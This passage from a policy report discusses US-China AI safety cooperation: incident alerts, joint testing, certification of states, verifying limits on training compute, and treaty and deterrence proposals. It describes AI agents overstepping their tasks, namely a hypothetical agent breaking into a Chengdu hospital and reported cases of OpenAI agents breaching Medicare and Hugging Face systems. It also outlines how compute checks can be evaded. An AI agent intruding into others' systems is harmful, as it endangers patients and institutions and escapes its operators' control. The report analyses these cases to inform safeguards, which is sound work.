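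According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has reasons to keep information from the other.

### An alert from detection to reply

Suppose a US developer is testing an agent and it breaks into a hospital's computers in Chengdu. The timetable below assumes that US law requires a prompt report and that both governments have staff on duty.

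| Hours after detection | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer's monitoring software notices connections to an unfamiliar Chinese address |
| 3 | Engineers confirm the break-in, stop the agent and save its records |
| 8 | The developer reports to CAISI |
| 14 | US officials decide that the incident meets the agreed threshold and alert Beijing |
| 16 | Chinese officials acknowledge the alert and tell the hospital to disconnect the affected machines |
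| 30 | Beijing replies that the hospital's records match the alert and asks about one further connection |

The alert would need to identify the hospital's machines, list the agent's commands, and indicate whether the agent copied data or left any software behind. It should also include when the developer stopped the agent and the name of an engineer who can answer questions. It would not need to include the model's weights or training methods.

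Beijing might still suspect that an American spy agency was passing off its own operation as an accident. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not under deliberate attack. Detailed records could help. If Washington lists the agent's commands before China has shared anything, the hospital can compare the list with its own logs. A match would support the American account, though it wouldn't prove that the alert was complete. If the logs showed activity after the agent had supposedly stopped, both sides would know they still had a problem.

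The timetable starts only when the developer notices the break-in. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach, and no channel between governments could have shortened that delay.

The channel would be much less useful if a criminal used a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 to attack a hospital in Ohio. Moonshot would not see the criminal's requests, so Beijing would have nothing to report. Washington could ask Beijing to help find the attacker, but that is ordinary police cooperation. For open-weight models, it would be more useful to warn other governments before release that a model has a dangerous new ability. The September texts cover "incidents" and do not clearly include such warnings.

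A channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after a US fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries now meet regularly and discussed crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). If AI staff also exchanged small technical reports every few weeks, they would be more likely to answer and believe a serious warning. Triolo adds that whether the channel survived would depend on how well both sides protected the sensitive information they received.

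### Testing models together

Testing institutes in different countries can share the work of assessing a foreign model, as Britain's UK AISI and the American CAISI did with Kimi K3. They did not need Beijing's permission. They published their joint results on July 23, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, so defenders had some notice of the model's hacking abilities before anyone could download it.

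They also had no power to delay the release, and they could run only some of their tests. A Chinese testing body with early access could have done more, and the results might have persuaded Moonshot to change the model before releasing it.

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing methods are easier to share than models because each country could use them on its own developers' systems without showing the other any weights.

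Some tests would still be unsafe to exchange. For example, a good test of whether a model can attack a power grid contains much of the knowledge needed for the attack. The countries could start with tests of whether an agent stays within its instructions or tries to deceive its operators, since both governments say they want to keep AI under human control. In EconoTimes, Chan suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

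Sharing methods would not require any developer to use them. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, argues that the US and Chinese governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. If both governments required the same tests, neither could object that its companies had to run tests that their rivals in the other country did not.

A wider international network of institutes, with ten members including Britain, the United States and the European Union, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It has run joint exercises to make its members' test methods more alike, but China does not belong to it. Its members also depend on developers for early access to models, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly refused UK AISI that access in September.

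### The UN and the summits

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a global dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to report on AI every year. The panel can give governments without their own testing institutes a common account of the evidence. It cannot inspect a company or stop a release, and its mandate excludes military AI.

The two leading AI powers also disagree about the UN's role. China wants the UN to be the "main channel" for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan.

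A separate series of AI summits began in 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. The summits have produced some specific promises, such as Z.ai's safety pledge in Seoul, but the governments set no penalty for breaking them.

### Certifying states instead of companies

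Trade restrictions could supply the missing penalty. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues propose jurisdictional certification. An international organisation would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI and check whether each state had adopted and enforced them, certifying states rather than individual companies or models. Members would ban imports from uncertified states if the goods contained AI or were made using it. They could also refuse to sell those states advanced chips.

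The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the United States also makes its own assessments. When it downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The sanction gave Mexico's government a reason to improve its supervision, and American inspectors did not have to check every Mexican aircraft.

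The other model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks are more cautious with customers from those countries. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that being on one of these lists, the "grey list", reduces the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. No treaty requires states to follow the FATF's standards, so this pressure comes almost entirely from the market.

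The FATF has put fairly large economies on its grey list, including Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, but it has been more lenient with the largest. In 2016 it found serious gaps in American rules on who really owns a company, but it did not list the United States. An AI organisation would face the same difficulty immediately, because the United States has no federal frontier safety law. Few members would want to ban products made with Claude or ChatGPT, and all would need American chips.

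A threat against China might not be credible either. Chinese companies sell more than $3 trillion of goods abroad every year, and they use AI to help design or make a growing share of them. Banning all of those goods would hurt the members badly, and China's government would know that. Members would also have to defend the ban under World Trade Organization rules. They could begin with a smaller step, such as keeping uncertified countries' AI out of public contracts.

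Open-weight models make enforcement harder. Officials can turn away an aircraft at the airport, but people can download a model without passing a checkpoint. If China refused certification, members could keep products built on Kimi out of their banks and hospitals, but they could not keep the model from criminals. Certification could therefore affect open-weight models mainly before release. If it led China to require tests for cyber and biological misuse before any company published weights, people everywhere would be safer, including those in countries outside the agreement.

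### How to check a limit on training

Certification can rely mostly on laws and public records, but a limit on training needs closer checks because either side could gain a great deal by cheating. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that states could eventually use six largely independent methods to check compliance with rules on work involving thousands of advanced chips. The methods draw on security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and information from staff. Many of the necessary tools still need to be built or thoroughly tested.

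| Method | What it can detect | What evades it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Large purchases and missing stock | Smuggling, and domestic chips left out of the count |
| Monitoring power | Large undeclared data centres | Small or scattered sites |
| Inspecting data centres | False records of what declared chips did | Work at undeclared sites |
| Mechanisms on chips | A chip's location or forbidden use | Tampering, and older chips without the mechanism |
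| Whistleblowers | Hidden sites and plans to cheat | Small, loyal or frightened teams |

Counting works best for new chips, because only a few factories can make the most advanced ones. Inspectors could record serial numbers there and later check that the chips were where their owners said. Chips already sold are much harder to account for. US officials spent months investigating Megaspeed, which suggests how slow the work can be. China would also have to open Huawei's supply chain to inspection, or the count would miss China's domestic chips.

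Very large training runs are easier to detect by their power use than small ones. At 40% of its maximum speed for 16-bit numbers, an Nvidia H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A developer that wanted to complete 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would need about 32,500 of these chips. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as 35,000 American homes. Satellite images could show the cooling equipment, and the electricity company would know about the demand. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only about 325 chips and less than half a megawatt, which a developer could hide in an ordinary warehouse. Newer chips perform more operations with the same power, so a training run of any given size will become easier to hide.

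Electricity figures also can't reliably show whether chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. For that, inspectors need access to the computers. A developer could give them a log of its training, with saved copies of the model from many points along the way. The inspectors would pick steps at random, run them again and see whether they got the recorded result. If the developer had falsified a share p of the steps and the inspectors checked k of them, the chance of finding at least one false step would be:

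1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 1% of the steps in a log were false, inspectors who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false step. They would also have to make sure that the log accounted for all the time the chips had been running, and they could examine only the data centres they knew about. Developers would worry that inspectors might steal their methods. To reduce that risk, inspectors could run the checks on sealed machines that reveal only whether the results match, but both governments would have to trust whoever built the machines.

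A chip can help prove its location. A trusted server sends it a coded message, and the chip uses a secret key to reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives in two thousandths of a second, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because networks cause delays. Someone who extracted the key could also reply from a computer near the server while the real chip was in another country. The location software that Nvidia plans to require from some cloud companies could provide early experience with such checks, but it was not designed for a treaty between rivals.

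An engineer may know things that machines cannot detect, such as that a company keeps a second data centre or has falsified its log. An agreement could let inspectors interview staff in private and could protect those who report cheating. Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems ready for this. The FRONTIER Act would not protect whistleblowers from being fired, and a Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret project could be prosecuted for espionage.

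No single method is enough, but combining them makes cheating harder. A developer would have to obtain uncounted chips, hide their power supply and trust everyone involved to keep quiet. The combined methods may be enough to detect a secret training run on the scale of the largest US models, but not a small run that uses better training methods or another model's answers. Any limit based on computing power would therefore need to fall over time, and inspections would have to become more intrusive as the permitted runs got smaller.

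### Letters, treaties and threats

Support for slowing AI development became more visible in 2026. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and Amodei's essay, with a nearly identical title, followed two months later. An open letter can make a slowdown easier for politicians to discuss, but it binds nobody. A company that slowed down in response to a letter would have no way to know whether its American or Chinese rivals had done the same.

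The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, has drafted a treaty that would bind them. MIRI believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. By the calculation above, 16 hidden H100s would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit.

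The limit is very strict. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2 in 2025 took about three times as much computing as the limit allows, so the treaty would forbid anyone to train another model like it from scratch. People could still use existing models. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would let developers build dangerous models below the limit.

The restriction on research may be the hardest to enforce, because a researcher can think of a better method at home, while a data centre needs land and power. The restriction would also stop some useful work, and governments could abuse the power to decide which research is dangerous. The treaty would do little about open-weight models that are already public.

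Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. Chan told AFP, in the Straits Times report, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. A treaty that froze AI at its present level would preserve that lead, so Beijing might refuse it. Trump opposes limits for different reasons. A major accident could change both governments' views, and a draft treaty would then save time.

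*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that rival states will not trust each other. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, who used to lead Google; and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer. The paper describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state tried to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could eventually bomb the data centre. The expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying.

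The comparison is with nuclear deterrence, in which neither side attacks because the other can always retaliate. But progress towards superintelligence might be harder to recognise than a missile launch, because it might consist of many small improvements inside a company. A state could act too early on poor intelligence, or notice too late. Sabotage might also achieve little, because a developer can keep copies of the weights in several places and resume training elsewhere. An attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a war between nuclear powers.

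Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of these dangers. They suggest that states agree on which projects would provoke a response, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections. With those additions, the proposal depends on much of the same verification as MIRI's treaty.

Deterrence would also make accidents more dangerous. Suppose agents from a US developer strayed into a Chinese company's training computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Under MAIM, Chinese officials would have been preparing for that kind of attack and might retaliate before the developer understood what its agents had done.
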